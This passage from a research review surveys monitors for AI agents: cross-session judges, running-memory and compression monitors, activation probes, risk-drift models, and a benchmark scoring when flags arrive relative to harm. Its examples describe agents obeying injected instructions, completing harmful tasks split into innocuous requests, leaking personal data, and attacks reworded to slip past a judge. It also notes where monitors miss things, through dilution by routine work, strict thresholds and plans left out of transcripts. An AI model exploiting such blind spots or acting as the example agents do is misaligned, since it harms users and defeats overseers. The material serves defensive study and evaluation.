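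*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a judge on attacks and on harmless work that resembled an attack. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read one session at a time, the complete log, or a buffer of the 50 most suspicious fragments. There was an original set of attacks and a harder set, in which another model had reworded sessions that the judge had flagged when reading them one at a time.

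| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms on harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 most suspicious fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Surprisingly, the judge was no better at catching attacks when it read the complete log than when it read single sessions. On the harder set, the complete log helped it catch five attacks it had otherwise missed, but it also missed six that it had caught in single sessions. The logs never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so missing evidence was not the problem. Azarafrooz attributes the result to dilution, in which a large amount of routine work makes a few anomalies seem unimportant.

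This is a small test with one family of models, and its author works for a security company. The harder set was also designed to defeat the single-session judge, which partly explains that judge's fall from 26 to 14. Still, the buffer had the highest recall on the harder set and the fewest false alarms, which fits the results from Brown and colleagues and from Isak and Dressman. The history seems to help most when something first picks out the parts worth reading.

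### Whose history is it?

All three studies gave the monitor requests or sessions that were already grouped correctly. A real service has to group them using accounts and other clues, and Sun and colleagues point out that it can make mistakes in both directions. It can leave one attack spread over several histories that may each look harmless, or combine unrelated requests from honest people into one history that may look like an attack.

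Brown and colleagues suggest that stronger identity or payment checks, similar to the customer checks banks must make, would make disposable accounts more expensive. A later paper by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues looks for related activity across many accounts instead of assuming it all comes from one. Neither approach fully solves the opposite problem, in which several people share one account, as with the reseller's account that Anthropic found. A laboratory whose members share an account could innocently produce a similar mix of requests.

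## How does a monitor read a whole run?

In a single long run, as in a long account history, the monitor has to find the few parts that matter and connect them, preferably before the agent does any damage.

### Three design choices

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by what part of the run it sees, when it scores and what it scores.

A monitor may see only the latest message, the whole run so far, or a selection from it. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding agents, also distinguishes monitors by whether they see the agent's tool calls, its written reasoning, or both. Written reasoning can reveal a purpose that tool calls leave unclear. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that written reasoning is becoming less dependable as a signal because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

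The timing of the scores determines what an operator can do with a flag. A monitor that scores each tool call before the call runs can stop an email from going out, while one that scores only finished runs can only help someone investigate after the email is sent.

Two monitors can also read the same text but score different things. One might rate how likely it is that the user's requests together serve a harmful goal, while the other rates the agent's latest action. Pramod and colleagues favour scoring the action, because only the agent can carry out the harm, whether its instructions came from the user or from a web page.

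Each time it scores, the monitor produces a suspicion score σₜ for step t. The first flag is the earliest scored step whose suspicion reaches the threshold θ:

t* = min { t : σₜ ≥ θ }

Suppose a monitor scores steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 of a run on a scale of 1 to 10, and the scores are 2, 3, 7 and 9. With a threshold of 7, the monitor first flags the run at step 6. With a threshold of 8, it first flags the run at step 8, and with a threshold of 10, it never flags the run. A lower threshold can therefore flag a harmful run earlier.

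### Rereading everything so far

The most direct design gives a language model the entire run so far for each score. One of Pramod and colleagues' monitors does this after every message and rates the intent of all the requests together. Another does it after each agent message and rates only the current action. Both need one model call per score and no special training.

General-purpose models can detect harm in short runs fairly well. *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 500 finished runs that averaged nine turns. Half of the runs were unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 97.6% of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 18% of the safe ones.

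A monitor that rereads a long run after every step processes far more text than one that reads it once. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), reading a 28-step run once takes 28,000 tokens, but rereading it from the start after every step takes 406,000. For a 200-step run, reading once takes 200,000 tokens and rereading takes 20.1 million. The longer run has about seven times as many steps but takes about fifty times as many tokens to reread, because the total grows with the square of the length. Services can avoid repeating some of the computation by storing it for text that the model has already read, but the run still has to fit into the model's context.

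A monitor needs context when the meaning of an action depends on something earlier. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to reconcile an invoice. The agent instead pays the right supplier the right amount. The payment looks correct by itself, and is unsafe only because the user had authorised a review, not a payment.

Extra context can also make a monitor worse. Dhodapkar and Pishori had a model judge each step of an office or technical task, first alone and then with the three most recent actions. With the extra context, the model caught 22 of 38 harmful runs instead of 20, but it also flagged 16 of 34 safe runs instead of 13. The differences are small, but they fit the researchers' explanation that the model became more likely to flag any run without getting better at telling harmful runs from safe ones. By contrast, Azarafrooz tested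 a judge on complete logs and found that routine work could make it less likely to detect real attacks.

Specialised safety models can have a different problem with long runs, because many were trained on single prompts and short chats. In Liu and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama Guard 3 raised no false alarms but caught only 6.8% of the unsafe runs. It often missed unsafe steps in the middle of a run.

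### Quoting the suspicious parts

Extract-and-evaluate is meant to keep the benefit of a full reading while splitting the work into two stages. An extraction model reads the complete run and selects the steps that deserve a closer look, keeping them in their original order. An evaluation model reads only those steps and produces the suspicion score. Pramod and colleagues' version makes two model calls for every message from the agent.

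*Back to Basics* explains that the two-step design might help with coding agents because it separates two jobs. A single-pass monitor has to find a subtle attack in a long, mostly harmless record while also judging whether the agent's innocent explanation for it holds up. Arike and colleagues, who introduced the two-step design in 2026, found that monitors often perform better when given less information.

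The design still requires rereading, since the extraction model has to go through the whole run. It also makes the final score depend on what that model leaves out. In the customer-feedback leak, the extraction model would have to quote both the harmless-looking step in which the agent collected personal details and the email that sent them. If it quoted only the email, the evaluation model might see nothing wrong.

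### Keeping a running memory

A monitor can avoid rereading the run by taking notes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called ShadowMem in the current version of the paper and MAGE in an earlier one. It keeps a short text about the user's intent, any security concerns and any resemblance to known attacks.

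Each time the agent proposes an action, a memory manager updates the notes using the old notes and the latest exchange. A judge then reads the notes and the proposed action, and approves or rejects it. If the judge rejects the action, the system blocks it and reports the reason to a human operator. Because neither the memory manager nor the judge rereads the full run, total compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

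In one of the researchers' examples, a user gets an agent to find a confidential strategy document, look up an outside contact and email them the document. The notes first record that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for a possible competitor. The judge approves the two searches and rejects the email.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as both the judge and the memory manager. They rewarded the judge for correct decisions and the memory manager for notes that led to correct decisions, with less credit for decisions further in the future. They then compared the system with judges that read the raw run. All the attacks succeeded when there was no defence.

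| What the judge reads | Model | Trained for the task | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw run | Qwen3-4B | No | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Raw run | GPT-5-mini | No | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12,700 |
| Raw run | Qwen3-4B | Yes | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Notes | Qwen3-4B | No | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Notes | GPT-5-mini | No | 0% | 0% | 8,100 |
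| Notes | Qwen3-4B | Yes | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Training made a bigger difference than the notes did. Without training, the systems with notes stopped every attack but also every harmless task. After training, the notes helped the systems stop more attacks and fewer harmless tasks, and cut token use by almost half. But the test was small. The attack rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the trained systems let through two of 24 attacks with notes and four without. The paper's task counts leave only 18 harmless tasks for testing.

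Notes can also be too short. With a higher penalty for long notes, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.3% to 20.8%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 83.3%. Removing the reference to known attack patterns had a similar effect on attack success. Removing the record of the user's intent mainly reduced the share of harmless tasks completed, probably because the judge no longer had information about what the agent was supposed to do.

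The attacks averaged 3.4 turns, and the longest had 24, so the test provides little evidence about runs of hundreds of steps. Training also gives the memory manager almost no direct incentive to keep a clue that will matter only much later. In the standard setting, a note gets full credit for the current decision, a quarter for the next and a sixteenth for the one after that, so a decision ten steps later counts for less than a millionth.

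On average, the system flagged an attack at almost exactly the turn when the agent proposed the harmful action. That is early enough to block an email, because the check comes before the action, but it gives an operator little warning.

### Compressing the finished run

A monitor with a running memory has to select what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. *TRACE*, from June 2026, describes a monitor that starts only once it has the whole run.

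TRACE uses two language models, a compressor and a reader. The compressor reads the run followed by 16 extra inputs that have been trained to gather evidence of risk. It produces a list of numbers at each of those 16 positions, and these lists together form the compressed evidence. The reader then gets both the original run and the compressed evidence, and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. The compressed evidence is meant to direct the reader to the important passages, while the original run provides the details lost in compression.

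With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE correctly classified 91.6% of the runs in the ASSEBench benchmark, compared with 83.1% for the researchers' implementation of MAGE. Its lead was only about one percentage point on two other benchmarks, Pre-Ex-Bench and R-Judge. The R-Judge test set has about 85 runs, so one point there is less than one run. TRACE had the highest accuracy on every benchmark in the main results, but not in all of the additional tests in the appendix. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning reached 90.8% on R-Judge and TRACE reached 80.5%.

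The researchers also tested the effect of length on 200 texts from the LongSafety benchmark. As the texts grew from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety score fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. This is good evidence that irrelevant material can push useful material out of a running memory. But the researchers had sorted each text's paragraphs from most to least relevant, which is particularly hard on a system that has to remember the beginning, and real agents don't produce evidence in that order.

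Despite the compression, TRACE still has to process the run with both models. On one graphics processor, it took 183 milliseconds and 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 167 milliseconds and 17 gigabytes for MAGE. The tests limited each run to 32,000 tokens, which a run adding 1,000 tokens per step would exceed after 32 steps. TRACE also needs the complete run, and a version that works during a run remains future work. Human reviewers can read MAGE's notes, which are in ordinary language, but not TRACE's compressed evidence.

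TRACE makes some of its mistakes in cases close to those where a whole-run monitor should help most. In one case, a user asked an agent to find every patient with Huntington's disease and email their information to a doctor. The agent searched the medical records and sent the list without checking whether the user had permission. TRACE classified the run as safe, and the researchers suggest this was because the run looked too much like routine office work.

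In another case, a user asked an agent to analyse a file that turned out to contain malicious code. The agent only displayed the file and explained what it was, but TRACE flagged the run, treating the presence of dangerous material as a dangerous action. This error would be especially disruptive for people whose job is to study such material.

### Diagnosing the source of the risk

A bare "unsafe" verdict gives a reviewer of a long run little idea where to look. AgentDoG, which researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in January 2026, is a family of small models trained to judge a whole run and classify what went wrong. Its diagnostic versions assign each unsafe run three labels:

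- the source of the risk, such as a malicious user or a corrupted tool result
- the way the agent failed, such as acting without confirmation
- the resulting harm, such as a loss of privacy or money

Liu and colleagues generated more than 100,000 artificial runs for training. For each run, they chose a combination of labels, had language models plan and write a matching story, and then checked the result. About 52% passed. The test set was ATBench, the same 500 runs they had tried GPT-5.2 on.

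The 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG caught 95.6% of the unsafe runs in ATBench and falsely flagged 10% of the safe ones. It therefore missed slightly more than GPT-5.2 but raised fewer false alarms, with a much smaller model. Its diagnoses were less reliable:

| Label | Number of categories | AgentDoG correct | Best general-purpose model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 8 | 82.0% | 41.6% |
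| Way the agent failed | 14 | 32.4% | 22.4% |
| Resulting harm | 10 | 58.4% | 38.0% |

AgentDoG correctly identified where the risk came from in four out of five cases, but it correctly identified how the agent failed in only one out of three. Some of its advantage over general-purpose models may come from its training on scenarios similar to those in the test, ATBench, with the same set of labels. The same process produced both the training runs and ATBench, although with different tools.

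Results from other researchers suggest that this matters. When Jiao and Anderson tested AgentDoG on ATBench, it scored 63.3, where 100 is perfect classification. Liu and colleagues' figures correspond to a score of about 93. The two teams may have used different versions of the benchmark, which could explain some of the gap. But AgentDoG also scored below 50 on three benchmarks that Liu and colleagues had not used.

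AgentDoG's formal definition counts a run as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. That works for the customer-feedback leak if "unsafe" takes into account what the agent had read before it sent the email. It works less well when the harm comes only from the combination of steps and no particular step is to blame.

For a closer look at one action, the researchers measure how much each earlier step raised the probability of that action:

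Δᵢ = log P(action | steps 1 to i) − log P(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

If step i raises the probability from 10% to 40%, Δᵢ is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. The researchers then remove individual sentences from the most influential steps to see which ones mattered. In one example, a user asked an agent to send money to Zhang Wei, and the agent found three contacts with that name. It guessed that the user meant a coworker, and the method identified that guess as one of the main causes of the payment.

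This could save a human reviewer a lot of reading, but the only evidence is a few examples. The scores are also based on probabilities from AgentDoG's own model, so they show what would have led that model to the action. The agent that took it might have had different reasons. The successor released in May, described in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), still combines whole-run judgement with diagnosis.

### Reading a model's internal activations

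A language model may process a clue without it affecting the final answer. As the model reads, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Jiao and Anderson tested whether activations contain evidence of harm that a safety model's verdict does not reflect.

One study compared pairs of runs in which every message and the final action were identical. The only difference was that one run's tool description lacked some information, which made the agent's use of the tool unsafe. Three safety models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe run the higher score. But a simple calculation on those models' activations ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time, and up to 98% of the time in general-purpose models.

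When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used, the ranking fell to near chance, so the signal wasn't just a reaction to any change in the text. They also found that unsafe tool use and openly harmful content left largely separate traces in the activations, so a detector trained on one may miss the other.

Jiao and Anderson used these findings to build a detector called TACIT. It passes the finished run through an ordinary language model, takes the activations from a middle layer and applies a formula:

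probability that the run is unsafe = σ(u · x + c)

Here x is the list of activations, and u and c are numbers that the researchers fitted to labelled runs. The function σ converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers did not change the language model, and the simplest version of TACIT fits only 5,121 numbers for a model with 4 billion parameters. More complex versions combine several of these formulas or several layers.

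TACIT reads the activations of a separate model that processes the agent's transcript, so an operator can use it without access to the agent's internal workings. However, it can't detect a plan that the agent has left out of the transcript.

The simplest version of TACIT averaged a macro-F1 score of 80.7 across six benchmarks and the best version averaged 86.2, while AgentDoG averaged 62.3. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to safe and unsafe runs. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing on a balanced test scores about 50. The best version of TACIT took 40 milliseconds to judge a run, compared with 53 for AgentDoG, because it didn't have to write out an answer.

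Most of that lead came from training on runs from the same benchmarks. When tested on each benchmark after training without it, the best version of TACIT averaged 65.7, compared with 61.1 for AgentDoG. It did well on R-Judge and ASSEBench but scored between 48 and 59 on the other four. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training runs had also reached 84.2 on the original test, only two points behind TACIT. Activations therefore seem to offer a fast and inexpensive way to build a monitor, but they don't solve the problem of recognising unfamiliar kinds of harm.

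### Predicting harm before it happens

All the monitors above judge what an agent has done or is about to do. SafetyDrift, a March 2026 system by Dhodapkar and Pishori, instead estimates the chance that a run will become harmful within the next few steps.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these three facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. In the customer-feedback case, reading the personal details would move the run from safe to mild, and saving them to a file would keep it at mild. Sending the email would move the run directly to violated, because it sends sensitive data out through a network tool and cannot be undone.

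The researchers then treat a run as an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain moves randomly from one state to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An absorbing state is one that the chain can't leave, and here that state is "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities by counting 2,375 moves in 285 runs:

| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
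|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. To find its chance within two steps, we add the chances that it commits the violation immediately (13%), stays at mild and then commits it (74% × 13%, or 9.6%), or moves to elevated and then commits it (13% × 7%, or 0.9%). The total is about 23.5%. For five steps, the paper gives 46.3%. If P is the table above written as a matrix, the chance of a violation within h steps from level i is the entry of Pʰ in row i and the "violated" column.

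An agent at the critical level has only a 29.5% chance of a violation within five steps, lower than at the mild level, because the table combines different kinds of task. Mild states were especially common in research and communication runs, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states were spread across all task categories.

The researchers therefore fitted a separate table for each category. In research and communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. It was between 56% and 67% in data handling, and below 5% from every level in system administration and debugging.

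Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if its five-step risk is above 85%, meaning that most similar runs went on to a violation when nobody intervened. Despite the name, the agent may still turn back, and an operator can still stop the run. The purpose of the monitor is to make that intervention possible.

The paper also concludes that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from the model's setup, which has no state for finishing the task safely. An agent at the critical level has a 7% risk at each step, so its chance of avoiding a violation for 100 steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. But the real runs lasted 8.3 steps on average, so the five-step figures are more useful.

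The assumption that the next level depends only on the current one is also not quite true. Including the previous level improved predictions of the next one from 75.3% to 81.6%, but it did not change the monitor's detection results, so the researchers kept the simpler version.

An operator has to know the category of the task to use SafetyDrift. Before each action, the monitor updates the risk level, looks up the chance of a violation and intervenes if that chance is above a threshold. On 72 test runs, it caught 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation and falsely flagged 4 of the 34 that didn't. Its warnings came 3.7 steps early on average.

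The paper reports that each check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. That is plausible for looking up a number in a table, but the rules could classify only 85% of the steps. The rest needed a language model, and the researchers' step-by-step judge took about 600 milliseconds per call. If classifying each remaining step took as long, the average across all steps would be about 90 milliseconds.

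A much simpler rule would have done about as well as the SafetyDrift monitor. Across all 357 runs, flagging every data-handling and communication task from the start would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and falsely flagged 20 of the 171 other runs (12%). SafetyDrift caught 95% of violations and falsely flagged 12% of other runs. Most of its success could therefore come from knowing the type of task rather than from tracking the agent's behaviour.

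A harder test would be to have the monitor distinguish the 80 data-handling runs that ended in a violation from the 20 that didn't, but the published detection rates combine all four categories. The labels came from the same rules the monitor uses to track risk, so even a perfect score would show only that it could predict when an agent would break those rules.

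## Do these monitors catch the harm in time?

Most tests record whether a monitor flagged a run but not when, so a flag raised after the harm is done still counts as a success. Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026 that also scores timing, and used it to test 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 runs. Many of the monitors scored very well on the usual measures but often flagged a harmful run before the agent had done anything harmful.

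### The runs

The benchmark covers decomposition attacks, in its split-task runs, and prompt injections that arrive in tool results.

| Kind of run | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 582 | 583 |
| Split tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 | – |
| Split tasks that the agent refuses partway through | – | 1,644 |
| Injected instructions | 1,881 | 947 |

The split requests come from DecomposedHarm, an earlier, human-checked dataset that breaks harmful agent tasks into requests that seem harmless. The dataset contains only the user's messages. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model with downloadable weights, wrote everything else, including the tool results, so no tools ever ran. The injection runs start from recordings in AgentDojo, an earlier test of prompt injection. The researchers cut each recording at about the point where the injected instruction arrived, and Gemma wrote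 a continuation in which the agent either obeyed or ignored the instruction.

Because one model wrote all the runs, they may share quirks that real runs lack. The researchers also gave Gemma the user's real goal when it wrote the split-task runs, which could have left clues for the monitors. To check, they had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful runs without access to the goal. One monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewritten versions, so this leak made little difference. The check doesn't show how a monitor would perform with real tools, which may fail or return unexpected results in ways Gemma didn't imitate.

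### The harm window

The harm window starts at E, the message in which the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, such as entering someone else's account. Later, at O, the agent commits to the user's final goal, and at X it makes the tool call that carries out the goal. Some of these points can coincide, but they always satisfy E ≤ O ≤ X. If the monitor's first flag is at message t*, its interval score for that run is

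1 if E ≤ t* ≤ X, and 0 otherwise.

The monitor's overall score is its average interval score over all harmful runs. Recall is more lenient because it also counts flags before E and after X.

Preparation, such as researching public information or writing a draft without sending it, doesn't open the window.

In the invented run below, a user wants to publish a coworker's medical records and splits the job into ordinary-sounding requests. A monitor scores the agent's messages from 1 to 10.

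| Message | What the agent does | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Looks up the coworker's job title on the company website | 2 |
| 6 | Drafts a post about the coworker's health | 5 |
| 9 | Announces that it will open the coworker's confidential medical file (E) | 7 |
| 10 | Opens the file | 8 |
| 15 | Announces that it will publish the file (O) | 9 |
| 16 | Publishes the file (X) | 9 |
| 18 | Reports that the file is online | 10 |

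The window lasts from message 9 to message 16. With a threshold of 5, the monitor first flags the draft at message 6, which is early and scores 0. With a threshold of 7, it first flags the draft at message 9, which is timely and scores 1. With a threshold of 10, it first flags the draft at message 18, which is late and scores 0. All three flags would count as successes when measuring recall. Raising the threshold can never improve recall, but here raising it from 5 to 7 improves the interval score.

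A threshold of 9 would also score 1, even though the agent would have opened the medical file several messages before the flag. The interval score therefore doesn't distinguish a flag that prevents all the harm from one that prevents only the last part. This matters most in long windows. One window in the benchmark lasts 44 messages, and a monitor could earn full credit by flagging near its end, after the agent had collected employees' passwords and logged in as one of them. The median window is 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for injections.

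An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, chose the start of each window in the split-task runs. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs, so the researchers left those out of the recall and timing results. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the runs independently, it chose exactly the same starting message in 27. The end of each window comes from the original dataset. In roughly 17% of the runs, the dataset marks a repetition of the damaging action instead of its first occurrence, so some late flags may have counted as timely.

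### Results on split tasks

The table shows four of the main configurations, with Gemma as the monitor. For recall and timing, the researchers considered only thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
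| The whole run so far | The intent of all the requests together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole run so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes that another model call extracted from the run | How suspicious the agent looks | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC and recall has the worst timing of the four. Of the 14 configurations that used a general-purpose model with a written prompt, ten could keep false alarms to 10%. These ten flagged 78–96% of the harmful runs but raised the first flag inside the window in only 6–50%. The other four gave 10–31% of the harmless runs their highest possible score, so no usable threshold met the 10% limit.

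Even the 49.5% figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each column after seeing the results, which an operator can't do. When they set the threshold in advance, using a separate sample of 58 harmless runs, the extracting monitor's first flag was timely in 37.8% of the harmful runs, early in 52.0% and late in 1.9%. It never flagged the remaining 8.3%. Late flags made up at most 3% for any monitor in this test, so mistimed flags were almost always early.

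The monitors' flags are mistimed partly because of how the window is defined. The monitor that rates the intent of all the requests also scores the user's messages, and it often flags a request just before the agent agrees to it. Because the window can start only at an agent message, this flag counts as one message too early. When the researchers counted only the monitor's scores on agent messages, its share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%. Starting every window four messages sooner also raised the monitors' shares by 14 to 27 percentage points, but the extracting monitor still reached only 63.3%.

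Larger models did not fully solve the timing problem. The researchers ran the monitor that rates the latest action on four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Its timely share rose from 26% to 94% on the injection runs but stayed between 47% and 52% on the split tasks without added requests. Asking the monitor to reason step by step, tested with the related model Qwen3.6, used 38 to 113 times as many output tokens and slightly lowered the AUC.

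One explanation is that models of all sizes tend to react to preparation. Another is that they correctly recognise a harmful plan, but before the point at which the benchmark counts a detection as correct.

### Is an early flag a failure?

The researchers examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or compiling a profile of a private person from public pages. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late. Only one was plainly a mistake, in which the monitor flagged an agent for reading its own operator's mailbox.

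The early flags therefore look like useful warnings. All of them were on runs that became harmful, and a company that stopped an agent at the drafting stage would prevent everything that followed. Pramod and colleagues call the interval score a lower bound on detection, because their labelling rule counts any flag on preparation as early.

They also note that stopping an agent before it does anything harmful disrupts its work, which is the argument for treating early flags as failures. A reviewer who opened the run at that point might find only a draft and dismiss the alert. Honest people also do the same preparation, as when companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training or journalists compile profiles from public pages. If one in a hundred people who ask for a phishing email is an attacker, a monitor that flags every such draft will be wrong about 99% of them.

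The benchmark can't show how often monitors flag harmless work that looks like an attack, because its harmless split-task runs are ordinary multi-step tasks that weren't designed to resemble attacks. A monitor that flags at most 10% of these runs could still flag most people who run phishing drills.

How serious an early flag is also depends on what happens next. The interval score counts only the first flag, on the assumption that it ends the run. If the flag only alerts a reviewer and the run continues, the monitor can still flag the harmful step later. Early flags are therefore a more serious fault in a monitor that blocks runs automatically than in one that helps people decide which runs to watch.

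Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found in *PASTABench* that monitors interrupt too early, although their 1,139 runs mostly involve accidents and carelessness instead of attacks. After each turn, a model decides whether to stop the agent. It must stop the agent once risk is visible but before harm becomes unavoidable, and name the right kind of risk. The best of the 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did both in 40.7% of the runs. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of the runs too early and 0.4% too late.

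An early stop in PASTABench is less clearly a useful warning, because it comes before any labelled sign of danger. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped an agent that was heating cooking oil while the oil was still at a normal temperature. Every run eventually contains a hazard, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often these models would interrupt an entirely safe run. GPT-4o may have been helped to first place by having proposed the original labels, which people then checked. It is a 2024 model, so its 40.7% is not a good estimate of what the best current models could do.

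### When the agent refuses

Sometimes the agent recognises the harmful plan by itself. To test how monitors react when it then refuses, Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful runs and made up to three copies of each. They ended one copy with a refusal at the first harmful point, one at the final goal and, where possible, one in between. A monitor sees the same steps as in the original run until the agent refuses.

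When the agent refused at the first harmful point, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of the runs on most models, although the researchers had set the thresholds to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs. In nearly all cases, the preparation before the refusal triggered the flag, not the refusal itself.

The monitor that rates the intent of all the requests did much worse, flagging 82–99% of these runs on nine of the ten models. It usually gave the refusal a score of 8 or 9 out of 10. If an agent refuses because a series of requests looks like fraud, this monitor seems to treat its explanation as confirmation that the user intends fraud.

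Whether these are false alarms depends on what the monitor is for. Pramod and colleagues count them as false because the agent never carries out the harm, so the flag takes a reviewer's time without preventing anything. A company looking for malicious users might want all of them, since the user was pursuing a harmful goal. The exact rates also depend on older labels. When the researchers later had the runs relabelled, the first harmful point moved in 294 of the 548 runs, typically to three messages later. The final labels would therefore place many of the refusals later.

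Agents may seldom refuse harmful tasks that are split into parts. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this with DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks that involve systems such as databases, code repositories and messaging services. Leading agents usually refused a task when they received it whole, but they refused far less often when they received it in parts, and often completed the harmful goal.

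DecompBench measures whether agents refuse, not whether a separate monitor would notice the harm. Its subtasks don't have to share a conversation, so an agent may see one without the others. The result shows why a company can't rely on an agent's safety training to stop a harmful task split into subtasks, but not how often an agent that can see all the earlier steps would refuse partway through.

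### Judging the action or the conversation

In Pramod and colleagues' injection runs, monitors that judge the agent's actions performed very differently from monitors that judge the content of the conversation. Every run contains the injected instruction, including the harmless runs in which the agent ignores it. The monitor that rates the intent of the whole conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent follows it. Its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, and it gave the highest possible score to 63% of the harmless runs.

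When the monitor read the same conversation but rated only the agent's latest action, its AUC rose to 0.985, and its first flag was inside the harm window in 94.9% of harmful runs. On split tasks, the same change lowered the AUC by only 0.008. With another pair of prompts, the AUC on injections also rose, from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

This supports the researchers' preference for scoring actions, since the agent carries out the harm under both threats. The timing is also easier in the injection runs because the agent is working on an ordinary task until the instruction arrives, so no preparation can set off an early flag.

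The comparison gives an advantage to monitors that judge actions, because the harmful and harmless injection runs differ in how the agent responds. Someone looking for malicious emails would want both kinds of run flagged, whether or not the agent obeyed. But for a monitor meant to stop an agent from doing harm, the difference in AUC is large enough to be convincing.

Specialised safety models had a related weakness in detecting injections. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on the split tasks without added requests and 0.80 on injections, while Qwen3Guard's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.63. These models check for categories of harmful content, none of which covers an agent obeying an instruction that its user never gave. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's list of forbidden behaviour slightly improved its results on split tasks but made no difference on injections.

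*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different reason for poor results on agent runs, which is that monitors have trouble with structured data such as tool calls. Its benchmark contains more than 1,000 runs, each made by inserting one of 12 kinds of problem into one step of a harmless run. These include injected instructions, privacy leaks and invented tool arguments. Among the 20 monitors tested, success was closely related to how well a model handles structured data (a correlation of 0.79) and almost unrelated to how well it resists jailbreaks. Accuracy did not fall in longer runs.

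Pramod and colleagues found little sign of that formatting problem in their runs. Presenting each message separately to the safety models changed their AUC by at most 0.019, which suggests that the models were checking for the wrong kind of problem rather than misreading the text. Both results may be right, because many of TraceSafe's problems are errors in the structure of a tool call, and a monitor must read that structure correctly to detect them.

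Chen and colleagues also conclude that general-purpose models consistently outperform specialised ones, but this is less clear from their simplest test, in which monitors only had to judge whether a run was safe. Many general-purpose models caught most of the unsafe runs but also flagged most of the safe ones, and several specialised models had better average accuracy across the two groups. No monitor averaged more than 63%, and guessing would average 50%.

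### The number of false alarms

Monitors get their best results on split tasks when they are allowed to flag one harmless run in ten, far more than a large service could handle. Pramod and colleagues note that earlier work on monitoring untrusted agents assumed that people could review only about 2% of runs. For a service with a million harmless runs a day, even 2% would mean 20,000 false alarms a day.

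Most of the researchers' main monitors can't meet the 2% limit on false positives. With Gemma, they tested three main configurations on both threats, and in five of the six combinations, every threshold that flagged anything also flagged more than 2% of the harmless runs. This happens when too many harmless runs receive the highest possible score. If 3% of them score 10 out of 10, even a threshold of 10 gives a false positive rate of 3%, and the only way to reduce it further is to turn the monitor off.

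One result gives a rough idea of how a stricter limit affects recall. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged a quarter of the split-task runs using whole-number scores. With a threshold of 9, it flagged about 14% of the harmless runs. With a threshold of 10, it flagged none of them, but it caught only 55% of the harmful runs. The test included only about 130 harmless runs, so even a monitor that flags 2% of harmless runs on average would have had about a 7% chance of flagging none.

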